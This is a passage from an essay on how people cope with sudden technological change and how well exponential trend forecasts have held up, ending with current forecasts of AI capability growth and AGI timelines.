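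People also disagree about what the old kitchens contained. The journalist Megan McArdle claimed that kitchens in 1953 had no stand mixers or blenders, and Balloon Juice replied that home stand mixers had been on sale since 1919. Who owned an appliance matters more here than when it was invented. Larry Summers, another economist who reviewed Gordon's book, described his grandmother as "at sea" in the home of her girlhood, but said his own childhood home would have suited him well enough. On Econlib, David Henderson answered that his childhood home in the 1950s had no running water until he was about seven. For a family like his, part of the great change Gordon described came after Krugman thought it was over.

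Gordon put the same point as a choice in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012). People can keep everything invented before 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, but nothing invented later, or they can keep later inventions such as the iPhone and Facebook but give up running water and toilets. Gordon reported that audiences laugh because they so obviously prefer the plumbing (Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers*). On The Technium, Kevin Kelly answered with photographs of farmhouses in Yunnan, in south-west China, where he had found families with mobile phones but no indoor plumbing. He took them to have made the opposite choice. The choice measures how much people value a technology, but a visitor from 1001 might value the toilet far more than the phone and still find the phone much stranger.

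Outside the home, the later changes look much larger. *The Office Test* (2011) replies to Cowen that offices had slide rules, typewriters and telephones in both 1918 and 1957, but by 2011 had computers running programs that nobody in 1957 could have imagined. *Krugman and Stross* (2009) gives an example from surgery. The writer's grandfather spent about six weeks in bed after gall bladder surgery in the 1950s, while the writer had the same organ removed on a Friday in 1998 and was back at work on Monday.

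The broadcaster's argument is stronger if being overwhelmed mainly concerns food, water, light and warmth, because rich countries had largely solved these problems by the traveller's time, 2001. It is weaker if being overwhelmed concerns work, medicine and communication, which were still changing quickly then. The imaginary grandmother was most surprised by how people live together, which is on neither list.

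### Visitors who really made the journey

Some people have encountered technology that was wholly or largely new to them. Fukuzawa Yukichi, a young samurai who had learned science from Dutch books, sailed to San Francisco with a Japanese mission in 1860, a few years after Japan ended two centuries of near-isolation. In his autobiography he recalled that his hosts proudly showed him the telegraph, electroplating and a sugar refinery. He already knew the principles, so the machinery hardly surprised him, but American customs did. People walked on expensive carpets in their shoes, men and women danced together, and nobody seemed to know what had become of George Washington's descendants.

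On a mission to Europe in 1862, Fukuzawa struggled to understand what a parliament was for and how political enemies could eat at the same table. Muragaki Norimasa, deputy leader of the 1860 embassy to Washington, wrote in his diary that the shouting in Congress reminded him of the fish market at home.

The much larger Iwakura mission toured America and Europe between 1871 and 1873 to decide what Japan should copy. Its chronicler, Kume Kunitake, reckoned that Europe had taken barely 40 years to reach the state he saw. The mission's members were often amazed, but they understood enough to estimate how far ahead their hosts were. They had also prepared for the trip, brought interpreters, and knew they would return home.

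The people of highland New Guinea had no such preparation. Perhaps a million of them lived in valleys unknown to outsiders when Australian gold prospectors, including Michael Leahy, arrived in the early 1930s. Half a century later, the film-makers Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed survivors for *First Contact* (film 1983, book 1987). Many remembered hiding or weeping with terror. They had taken the pale strangers for the spirits of the dead. When an aeroplane landed, people threw themselves on the ground.

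The highlanders soon began to test their theory. Some inspected the strangers' excrement and concluded that the strangers were only men. Leahy's party also shot people, so much of the highlanders' fear was justified. By the mid-1960s highlanders were growing coffee for export and had elected members to the territory's House of Assembly. Their shock was about as strong as any on record, and their first explanation was wrong, but they still coped. However, the interviews depend on memories 50 years old, and those who coped worst may not have lived to be interviewed.

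In October 1984 a Pintupi family of nine, two women and their seven sons and daughters, came into contact with settled Australians for the first time. They had been living by hunting and gathering in the Gibson Desert, which most of their relatives had left about two decades earlier. One of the sons, Warlimpirrnga, later told the BBC that he had thought the first white man he saw was a bad spirit. The family had seen aeroplanes overhead and hidden from them. Relatives who spoke their language persuaded them to come to the settlement of Kiwirrkurra, where food was plentiful and water came out of pipes. Within a few years Warlimpirrnga was exhibiting paintings in Melbourne. Two of his brothers also became well-known artists, while a fourth brother went back to the desert.

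The Pintupi family's experience is the nearest thing to a test of Urban's unit. Urban thought a hunter-gatherer who saw the towns and ships of 1750 would probably die, and that a man from 1750 would die in 2015. The Pintupi family were hunter-gatherers who arrived in 1984, so they had crossed nearly two units, and none of them died of shock. The test is imperfect because they arrived in Kiwirrkurra, a tiny desert settlement much less startling than Manhattan. But neither this case nor New Guinea supports Urban's guess that the sight of more advanced technology can kill. Foreign diseases and violence have killed enormous numbers of people after first contacts, and would be a greater danger to a time traveller than amazement.

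Prisoners released after decades are somewhat like visitors from the past, because they have missed much of what changed outside. Otis Johnson left a New York prison in 2014 after 44 years. He told Al Jazeera that he saw people in Times Square with wires in their ears, apparently talking to themselves, and wondered whether they were all secret agents. The variety of food in the shops also puzzled him. The criminologists Marieke Liem and Maarten Kunst (2013) interviewed 25 people who had served life sentences averaging 19 years. They found lasting distrust, difficulty with decisions, disorientation in crowds and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Prison itself probably caused much of this, since people who stay in one town for 19 years do not usually develop such symptoms. Johnson's first impressions show that missing 40 years of new technology can confuse someone, but the more serious failures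 to cope have other causes.

None of these journeys spans a millennium. Johnson missed 44 years, though he could watch television. The Japanese visitors were a few decades behind in the technologies that interested them. The highlanders and the Pintupi family lived in the twentieth century, like the people they met, and their societies had histories as long as anyone's. Stone axes and aeroplanes were in use at the same time, so the gap between them can't be measured in years.

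In some respects the Pintupi family and the highlanders faced a wider technological gap than an English traveller from 1001 would, since he would already know iron, writing, wheels, towns and mills. But he would have less help. The Pintupi family had relatives to explain things in their own language, and the highlanders were on their own land and in large numbers when they met the strangers. The traveller would know none of his living relatives, and almost nobody in 2001 could understand his English.

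### What it helps to expect

The contrast between Fukuzawa and the highlanders supports the argument from expectation, which Dwayne made on the mailing list in 1998. Fukuzawa had read about the telegraph, and it did not shock him. The highlanders had no idea that such people or machines existed, and it took time for their terror to fade. But Fukuzawa was expecting particular machines, and the argument requires that living with change alone makes people better prepared for unknown things.

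Alvin Toffler thought that living with change could instead make people less able to cope with more of it. In his bestseller *Future Shock* (1970), he argued that too much change in too short a time makes people ill, confused and unable to make decisions. He modelled the idea on culture shock, the distress people feel in a foreign country, but thought future shock was worse because people can't go back to the society they knew. He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. People spent some 650 of them in caves, and most of the goods in daily use in 1970 had appeared within the 800th. If Toffler was right, the traveller from 2001 might arrive in 3001 already worn out by change, while the one from 1001 would start fresh.

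Toffler's medical evidence came largely from a scale by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe. It gives 100 points for the death of a spouse, 73 for a divorce, 50 for a marriage and 12 for Christmas. Rahe and colleagues scored some 2,500 American sailors before they went to sea and then counted their illnesses aboard. Men with more points fell ill more often, but the correlation was only about 0.12, so the scores accounted for between 1 and 2 per cent of the variation in illness. None of the 43 events on the scale is the arrival of a new technology. The half-century of change since 1970 has also not brought the mass breakdown that Toffler warned of. Some people may react to rapid change by rejecting it. Krugman and Stross discussed whether future shock leads to religious fundamentalism, according to The Rumpus' *Charlie Stross Talks Happy Slapping, Robot Chauffeurs with Paul Krugman*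 (2009), but this is a different response from the illness Toffler described.

Sam Altman took the more cheerful view in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay. He wrote that wonders become routine and people then take them for granted. As with Kelly's mirage, the steep part of the curve always seems to lie ahead. He also made almost the same comparison as the broadcaster, writing that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would look at modern work and think people had "fake jobs" and were playing games to amuse themselves. He hoped people today would think the same of the jobs a thousand years from now.

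Altman heads a company that sells AI, so he has a reason to call the transition gentle. His farmer is still believable, and resembles Fukuzawa in finding the purposes of the rich harder to follow than their machines. But the essay's main argument applies to people who live through the ten centuries of change and can get used to it a little at a time, not to a traveller who skips them.

A visitor from the past may be astonished by technology that people of the later era take for granted. Krugman (2022), in *Technology and the Triumph of Pessimism*, uses Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* to ask why progress has not made people happier. In Krugman's retelling, the hero travels from the 1880s to 2000, where his hostess astonishes him by playing a live orchestral performance over a kind of speakerphone. People who now have almost any recording at hand are not astonished and, in Krugman's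 view, are no more satisfied. What the hero already knew also limits his amazement. Telephones existed in the 1880s, so he could understand the device as soon as his hostess explained it.

Stories about the future can lead people to expect the wrong changes. Krugman recalled that visitors to the New York World's Fair of 1964 came away expecting undersea cities and supersonic transport everywhere. In the opening of his conversation with Stross, which a reader posted under Slashdot's *Charlie Stross, Paul Krugman Discuss the Future* (2009), he said that things seemed to have changed less in the past 30 years than he had expected. Stross replied that a lot had changed, but not in the direction people had expected. Since the early nineteenth century, the most visible change had been in the speed of transport. In 1809 it took a couple of days and perhaps a month's wages to cross the counties around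 London by stagecoach. By 2009 the same time and money would take someone from Montreal to New Zealand. But transport speeds had levelled off by then, and computing and communication had changed instead. A science fiction reader from 2001 would thus arrive in 3001 with many mistaken expectations, but he would still be better prepared than the traveller from 1001, who had little reason to imagine that human tools could transform the world at all.

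### How quickly people took up chatbots

AI chatbots are a recent and very large test of how people react to a machine that would once have seemed magical. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By July 2025, about 700 million people used it every week, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, according to a study by OpenAI and the economist David Deming. In *Technology and Social Change*, Krugman (2026) thinks this may be the fastest adoption of a major technology in history. As Narayanan and Kapoor warned, user counts are a poor measure of how much people rely on a tool, but these are good evidence that talking with a computer did not overwhelm the people who tried it.

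ChatGPT's users were somewhat prepared for it, because films and novels had made talking computers familiar long before anyone could buy one. In the 1968 film *2001*, for example, HAL talks with the crew. ChatGPT was also easy to use, since people only had to type a question in their own language. They adapted almost at once and without much shock, even though most of them had no idea how it worked and its makers could not fully explain its answers.

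In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only one in ten were more excited than concerned. Krugman points out that technologies such as contraception and smartphones can change society profoundly while adding only modestly to economic output. A visitor could learn to use a chatbot in a minute but take years to understand how it had changed schools, offices and friendships.

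Chatbots are easy to use, which suggests that a more advanced world need not be harder to live in. A visitor from 1001 could not have read a street sign in 2001. If machines in 3001 can understand speech, teach their users and look after people who make mistakes, a visitor from 2001 might need less skill to survive there than the earlier visitor would have needed in 2001. Like Finney's insects, the visitor to 3001 might manage without understanding the minds in charge.

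## How forecasts from exponential trends have fared

It is too early to check a forecast for 3001, but many forecasts that extended technology trends by 10, 20 or 30 years have reached their target dates. On the whole they did badly, though forecasts about computers did much better than the rest.

### Stine's curves

In May 1961 G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, published an essay called "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, which reprints part of that essay, Stine began with the speed of travel. People could run at about 10 miles an hour in 30,000 BC and ride at 30 by 2000 BC. Trains went from 10 miles an hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905, and aeroplanes from 30 in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in 1952. Each kind of vehicle approached a limit, but a faster kind replaced it, so the combined curve kept getting steeper.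 Kurzweil later made the same kind of argument about computing paradigms.

Stine's speed curve bent upwards even on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where an exponential would be straight. It still bent upwards when he made the time axis logarithmic too, so he extended it until it became vertical, in 1982. He wrote that manned vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds" by then, and he worried that the date was too cautious. He extended the curves for other quantities in the same way and claimed that all the curves would become vertical before 2000.

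| Curve | Stine's forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of travel | Nearly infinite by 1982 | By 1982 nobody had beaten the Apollo crews' 25,000 miles an hour or so |
| Energy under one person's control | The output of the Sun by 1981 | In 2001 all of humanity together used about 30 trillion times less |
| Life expectancy | Anyone born after 2000 lives forever, barring accidents | A newborn at the end of the century could expect about 66 years |
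| Population | No room left on Earth early in the twenty-first century | Population doubled between 1961 and 2001, but its percentage growth slowed |
| Circuits in a computer | Perhaps as many as in a human brain (he guessed four billion) by 1970 | A single chip first held four billion transistors around 2012 |

The forecast about computers was decades early, but it came true. Sullivan checked the essay in 1996 and credited Stine with foreseeing the growth of computing power. He also called it a "good move" that Stine had put no date on a picture of a lunar colony with a swimming pool and a golf area.

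Stine had good reasons to distrust cautious forecasts. He recalled that American Air Force officers had drawn the speed curve in 1953 and used it to predict that something would reach orbital velocity late in 1957, which is when Sputnik did. More conservative forecasts put the first trip to the Moon far too late. Shortly after Sputnik, the director of a well-known planetarium expected it in about 2000. *Look* magazine, drawing on scientific opinion in early 1958, expected it in the 1990s. Two years later the magazine moved the date to between 1967 and 1969, which proved right. These results gave people reason to trust the steepest curve, but it stopped working soon afterward.

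Stine admitted that the speed curve didn't show how anyone would travel that fast, but he concluded that a scientific breakthrough must be coming, probably within a few years. This reasoning is backwards, because the curve can continue only if something keeps pushing speeds up. In *STINE*, a message to the Extropians list, Broderick (1997) called the trends "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". He wrote that no runner will ever cover a mile in a tenth of a second, even though athletes keep breaking records.

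Stine drew all his curves by the same method, so their agreement was no evidence that the method worked. A ship travelling close to the speed of light needs an enormous amount of energy, for example, and his energy curve showed each person having a star's worth. He advised writers to consider all the trends together because they seemed to support each other in this way.

Stine never really gave up his forecasts. When Broderick asked him about the essay in the 1990s, he replied with the title of a much milder follow-up, "Science Fiction is STILL too conservative". Broderick contrasted Stine's infinities with the "modest" projections that British Telecommunications had published in 1996. Those projections were also wrong about an average Western lifespan of 100 years by 2020 and, possibly, an AI that emulated the human brain by 2016.

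In 2001, Kurzweil repeated the forecast about life expectancy. He wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human lifespans every year and that within a decade it would add more than a year every year, after which people's remaining years would increase as they aged. Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it did not accelerate as he expected over the next decade.

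### The Year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. The list is a better test than Stine's essay because it covers many fields and doesn't depend on curves that run to infinity.

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts independently score each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent met that standard. Muehlhauser (2016) describes this method in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

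Accuracy varied by field. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right. No more than about half were right in the other eight fields, which Albright lists as transport and infrastructure, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, the environment, and lifestyle. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst-rated included human hibernation, for which Kahn and Wiener had made two forecasts, and mining with nuclear explosives.

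Albright thought computing was easier to forecast because in 1967 its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities were rising. Cheaper equipment also let more people experiment with it, which kept the trend going. That is plausible, but some computing forecasts were also easier to get right. Large companies already used computers in 1967, so it was fairly safe to predict that businesses would use more of them. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts of the time to judge the same 100 innovations, so we don't know how hard the list was.

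Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to judge. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser took this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive by 2000. He considered a weaker reading but rejected it because they also gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with chances as high as five in six, so they must have thought the main list had even better chances. Kahn and Wiener were much more overconfident than untrained people in tests of general knowledge, who are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure.

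John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, concluded that someone who in 1966 had projected the historical pace of progress in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. The forecast would have been too low only in electronics. Kay suspected that exceptional progress in electronics had misled people about how fast everything else was changing. He added that some of the missing inventions, such as automated grocery shops, were technically possible but unwanted. Krugman, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, agreed that Kahn and Wiener had foreseen all the main parts of the information technology revolution, but said that most of their predictions, such as "individual flying platforms", never came true.

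Broderick quotes a 1973 forecast by the futurist FM-2030 that shows the same pattern. FM-2030 foresaw faxes, satellite phones and something like the internet, but also hypersonic passenger planes and a dramatic delay in ageing by 1985.

Forecasters who rely less on trends can do even worse. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, examined 40 "breakthrough technologies" that the editors of MIT's *Technology Review* picked between 2001 and 2005 after consulting experts. Of the 33 for which he could find market figures, only four had annual sales above $10 billion by about 2015, and 14 had sales below $100 million. The editors missed smartphones, with sales of $400 billion, and cloud computing, with $175 billion. Funk blamed their search for breakthroughs in university science and recommended examining how costs and performance improve. Sales are a harsher test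 than Albright's, since a technology can matter before it makes much money, but the comparison suggests that forecasters should not respond to bad extrapolations by ignoring trends.

### Why gradings of Kurzweil range from 7 to 94 per cent

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, and several people have since graded its predictions. John Rennie reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) that Kurzweil judged 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", for a total of 94 per cent. By "essentially correct" he meant that they would come true within a few years. Kurzweil then defended his record at length, subject by subject, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). His admirers usually quote 86 per cent, which comes from a larger set of 147 predictions.

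The researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to mark Ray Kurzweil's predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine people went through 172 statements about 2009 in random order and rated each on a five-point scale from true to false. They judged roughly half the statements right and half wrong, which *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* calls pretty good for ten-year predictions. For 2019, 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements. Slashdot gives the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false.

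| Who marked | What they marked | Share judged right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | about 50% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% |
| A stricter independent critic | A Wikipedia list that a supporter cited for the 86% figure | 7% |

Part of the gap comes from how generously each assessor interprets the wording of the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. He counted this as correct because such devices existed, and argued that he had never said they would be common. He also stood by a prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common. Rennie answered with a 2008 market survey's forecast that even by 2015 such chips would have only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest.

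Scores also differ because people disagree about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil often combined a safe claim with a bold one. He correctly predicted that personal computers would come in many sizes, but he also wrote that people would commonly wear them in clothing, rings and earrings, which was wrong. Suppose each prediction has three parts and each part has an even chance of being right. Someone who marks the parts separately will give 50 per cent, while someone who requires all three to be right will give about 12 per cent. A reader who disagreed with Armstrong's generous marking required every part to be right and arrived at 10 to 20 per cent.

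Vague wording can raise or lower a forecaster's score. A charitable assessor will find some sense in which a vague prediction came true. But a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that an assessor who misunderstands what Kurzweil meant will usually end up with a false prediction, because most statements about the future that nobody has thought through are false.

A correct prediction also shows little if it was easy to make. Kurzweil's admirers praise him for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks. Rennie replied that the French already did this in the 1980s on Minitel, a state-run service with almost three million terminals by 1987.

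Armstrong's gradings are probably the most useful of the four, because outside volunteers marked separate statements on a fixed scale, although they came from internet forums where people were interested in the future. The gradings suggest that Kurzweil did about half as well over 20 years as over ten. His defenders reply that his predictions were right but early. If he was always about ten years early, markers should find his 2019 predictions mostly true in 2029. If he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does, that should take until 2039. The difference matters for longer forecasts, because a constant delay becomes less important as the period grows, whereas an error in the rate produces longer delays.

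### Which trend formulas predict best

Costs are easier to score than descriptions of daily life. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They took each year in turn, fitted a formula to the data up to that year, and compared its forecasts with what happened next. They tested six formulas, of which two matter most here:

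*C* = *B* · e^(−*at*) (Moore's law)

*C* = *B* · *x*^(−*w*) (Wright's law)

*C* is the cost of one unit after inflation, *t* is the year, *x* is the total number of units ever produced, and *B*, *a* and *w* are constants. In this generalised Moore's law, costs fall by the same percentage every year, regardless of what anyone does. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, costs fall as manufacturers gain experience.

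Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reached the same result, and in the vast majority of its tests both formulas erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Nagy and colleagues explain that the two are hard to separate because total production grew roughly exponentially in nearly every industry they studied. If total production *x* grows in proportion to e^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes *C* = constant × e^(−*wgt*), which is Moore's law with *a* = *wg*.

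Over a thousand years, the two laws give very different forecasts. If each doubling of total production cuts unit cost by a fifth, and production doubles every three years, costs fall by about 7 per cent a year under either law, and a billion-fold after 280 years. By then, production has doubled 93 times. If all the units made at the start weighed one gram in total, the units made by the end would outweigh the Earth. Production can't keep doubling like this unless the units shrink, as transistors did, and under Wright's law costs stop falling when production stops doubling.

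A formula by Nordhaus that combines both laws fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A formula with more adjustable constants can fit random variation in past data, which makes its forecasts worse. Kurzweil's double exponential carries the same risk because it adds a constant to an ordinary exponential to match the twentieth century more closely.

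The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than those between formulas. Nagy and colleagues also found that information technology improves along the same kind of curve as other technologies, but faster, which fits the estimates Singh and colleagues made from patents.

### How errors grow with time

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) examines how far wrong such forecasts are likely to be. It begins with three ways of generating electricity. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no lasting trend. Nuclear power became two or three times more expensive after the 1950s, and for decades experts forecast costs about a third of the actual ones. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

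They treat the cost of an improving technology as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average yearly change, called the drift, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock of typical size *K*. After a shock, the cost continues from its new level instead of returning to its old trend line, so shocks accumulate.

Suppose a forecaster has recorded *m* yearly changes and predicts the cost *τ* years ahead. There are two sources of error. The future shocks have a combined variance of *K*²*τ*, because the variances of independent shocks add up. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from *m* noisy changes, and the variance of that estimate is *K*²/*m*. The mistake repeats every year of the forecast, so the error it causes has a variance of *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Together they give

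variance of the error ≈ *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The full formula multiplies this by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) because the forecaster must also estimate *K*. With 20 years of data, this factor adds only 12 per cent.

With *m* = 20, a forecast 20 years ahead has a variance of *K*²(20 + 20), so the typical error is about 6.3*K*. For a forecast 1,000 years ahead, the variance is *K*²(1,000 + 50,000) and the typical error is about 226*K*. The table applies these results to three technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of *μ* and *K*. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the ranges in brackets.

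| Technology | *μ* | *K* | Fall in cost over 20 years | Fall in cost over 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 22,000 times (4,800 to 100,000) | 10^217 times (10^194 to 10^241) |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 7.4 times (2.9 to 19) | 10^43 times (10^29 to 10^58) |
| Electric cookers | −0.02 | 0.04 | 1.5 times (1.2 to 1.9) | 500 million times (60,000 to 4 trillion) |

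The 20-year forecasts are useful. Even at the low end of the forecast range, the price of transistors falls by a factor of nearly 5,000. Every value in the thousand-year range for transistors is impossible, because a fixed sum of money would buy far more transistors than there are atoms in the observable universe. The formula allows for random shocks and for a badly estimated drift, but it assumes that the true drift never changes, and over a millennium a change in the drift is the main thing that could make the forecast wrong. Even for cookers, the thousand-year range runs from far below Yak Wax's several billion to far above it.

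Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on about 6,400 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, apparently because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. Allowing for this tendency raises the typical error in a 20-year forecast for transistors from a factor of 4.6 to about 8. Beyond 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of their records are long enough to test this.

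They made forecasts only for technologies that were already improving. They dropped 13 of the 66 technologies in their collection, including crude oil and nuclear power, because the records for those 13 showed no statistically significant improvement. Their results therefore measure how well an established trend continues, not how likely a new technology is to start one.

The formula also gives a rough rule for how far to trust a trend. When a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back (*τ* > *m*), misjudging the drift adds more error than future shocks do, so the forecast depends mainly on having measured the trend correctly. Yak Wax extended Moore's law about 30 times further ahead than its record went back.

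### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI have much shorter records. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update of its measurements of task length, gives different doubling times depending on where the fitted data begin. The table extends each trend from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to tasks that would take a person 2,000 hours, or one working year.

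| Data fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year | Working-year tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | end of 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | autumn 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | late 2027 |

The dates differ by only about two years, but after a decade, tasks on the fastest trend would be more than five million times longer than tasks on the slowest. METR based the fastest trend on only two years of data, so by Farmer and Lafond's rule it is a weak guide beyond about 2028.

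METR can no longer check these trends properly. It estimated "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to build because someone has to measure how long skilled people take to do them. The measure also requires only a 50 per cent success rate, which few employers would accept.

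Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. The best score rose from 125.8 with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and in September 2026 it put the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. Someone who extended the index's trend in early 2024 would have forecast too little progress, whereas Stine forecast too much.

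A steady rise in the index can describe the same history as an exponential rise in task length. If the index gains 15 points a year while task lengths double every four months, each doubling corresponds to a gain of five points. The index then plots as a straight line and task length as a steepening curve, so neither shape alone shows how much the systems will change people's lives.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, are among those who expect faster progress. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would become able to complete tasks that take a person a working year in the second half of 2028. Building a successor without human help is more demanding, but Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system will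 do so by the end of 2028 at roughly 60 per cent, The Decoder reported in May 2026.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found expectations of much slower progress. The median expert on its panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of accurate predictions, expects it in 2047.

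Much of the disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different things. The panel's definition requires AI to do better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could complete year-long programming tasks and still fail this test because it didn't outperform enough lawyers or teachers. The wording of the question alone makes a four-year difference on the forecasting site Metaculus, where users in July 2026 expected "weakly general AI" in 2028 and the "first general AI system" in 2032.

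Forecasters also disagree about whether the trends will last and what they measure. Those who expect faster progress think AI that helps with research will sustain it when budgets can no longer grow so quickly. Those who expect slower progress doubt that success on well-defined tests will carry over to work with vague goals and results that nobody can quickly check. Kahn and Wiener's record gives some support to each side. Their forecasts did well where costs and capabilities were already following a measured trend, as AI capabilities are now, but often failed when they depended on other technologies or on what people would want. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Those results are more direct evidence of what AI systems can do than of when they will outperform professionals in every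 office job.
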